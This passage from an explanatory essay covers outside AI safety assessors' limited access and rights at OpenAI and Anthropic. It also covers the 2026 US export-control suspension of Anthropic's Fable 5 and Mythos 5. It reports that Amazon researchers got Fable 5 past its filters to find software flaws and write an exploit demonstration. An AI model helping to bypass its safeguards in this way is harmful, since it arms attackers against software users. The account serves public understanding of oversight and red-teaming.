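| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessment team | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Narrow redactions of non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
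| Whether it can delay publication | No such right reported | It can request a delay | It can request a delay |
| Other limits on publication | The company has no veto | Claims from employee conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Even a narrow-sounding right to redact can let a developer remove a great deal of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Readers know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR says much of the hidden evidence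 had more than one plausible interpretation.

OpenAI's assessors have similar rights to explain what they could not see or publish. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that employees told Apollo, for example, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on evidence that the public never sees, including results about internal models.

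Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assignments were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer with doubts like Boisjoly's might not want to start a conversation under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

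Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program does not meet the promise. He considers METR's assignment one of the more substantial. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities there. Goodfire's work will mainly inform OpenAI's researchers, which he thinks makes it closer to contract work than to independent review. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

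### When the US government overruled a release

The assessors can criticize a release, but nothing in the announced terms appears to let them stop one. The US government halted a release in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

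In a statement that evening, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the national security concern. According to Bove, the administration feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. A US official confirmed the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

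Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the tests with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed only routine defensive abilities, which its filters block as a margin of safety.

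Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular examples were not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about how much further a determined attacker could have gone with the same method. The government does not seem to have published its own analysis, so outsiders must rely mainly on the account of the company whose decision it overruled. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

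On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. By then Anthropic had been working with the government on a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

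The burden of proof was the reverse of that in the Challenger call. Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could resume, even though they had not given it a detailed account of their concern at the start. That protects the public if the danger is real, but a company cannot plan for a standard that nobody has written down. The order was also imprecise, since a rule about foreigners took the model away from Americans too. The government also had interests of its own. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

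Anthropic has since proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would presumably score low on added ability. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. If officials had tested Fable 5's filters in May, they might have raised the same objection before the launch, when a delay would have disrupted far fewer users.
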